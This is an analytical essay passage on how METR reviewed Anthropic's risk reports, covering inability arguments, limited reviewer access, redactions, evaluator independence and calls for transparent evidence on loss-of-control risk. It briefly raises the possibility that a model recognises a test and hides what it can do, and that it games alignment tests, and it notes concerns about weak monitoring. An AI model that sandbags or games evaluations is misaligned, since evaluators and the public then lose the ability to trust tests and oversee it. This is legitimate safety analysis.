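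The argument that a model is safe because it can't do something depends less on how anyone feels about AI. Someone who regards Claude as a friend and someone who regards it as an alien can give it the same difficult task and see whether it fails. A failure is not conclusive, since a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, and the report lists this among the limits of its argument. A model's inability also offers no reassurance about its successor, which may be able to do the same task.

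Because the report separates its claims, outsiders can challenge each one. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the support for two of the claims unsatisfying. Separate claims are much more useful than a bare estimate of 2% or 20%, which critics can judge only by who gave it.

Even so, METR's review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. But METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that appeared only in the internal version and that outside readers could not examine.

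Anthropic has since given METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This removes one possible source of bias, but an evaluator with no shares can still identify with one side of the debate over AI risk.

METR used the new access Anthropic had given it to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, finding it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

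Although evaluators had more access, the public could not see most of the evidence they found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an evaluator's prior beliefs matter most when evidence is ambiguous. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss-of-control risk is still too young for people to develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. She adds that it is hard to tell whether models do well on alignment tests because they are aligned or because training taught them to game the tests. Two evaluators could interpret the same redacted test result in these two ways, and outsiders could not tell which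 evaluator had better reasons.
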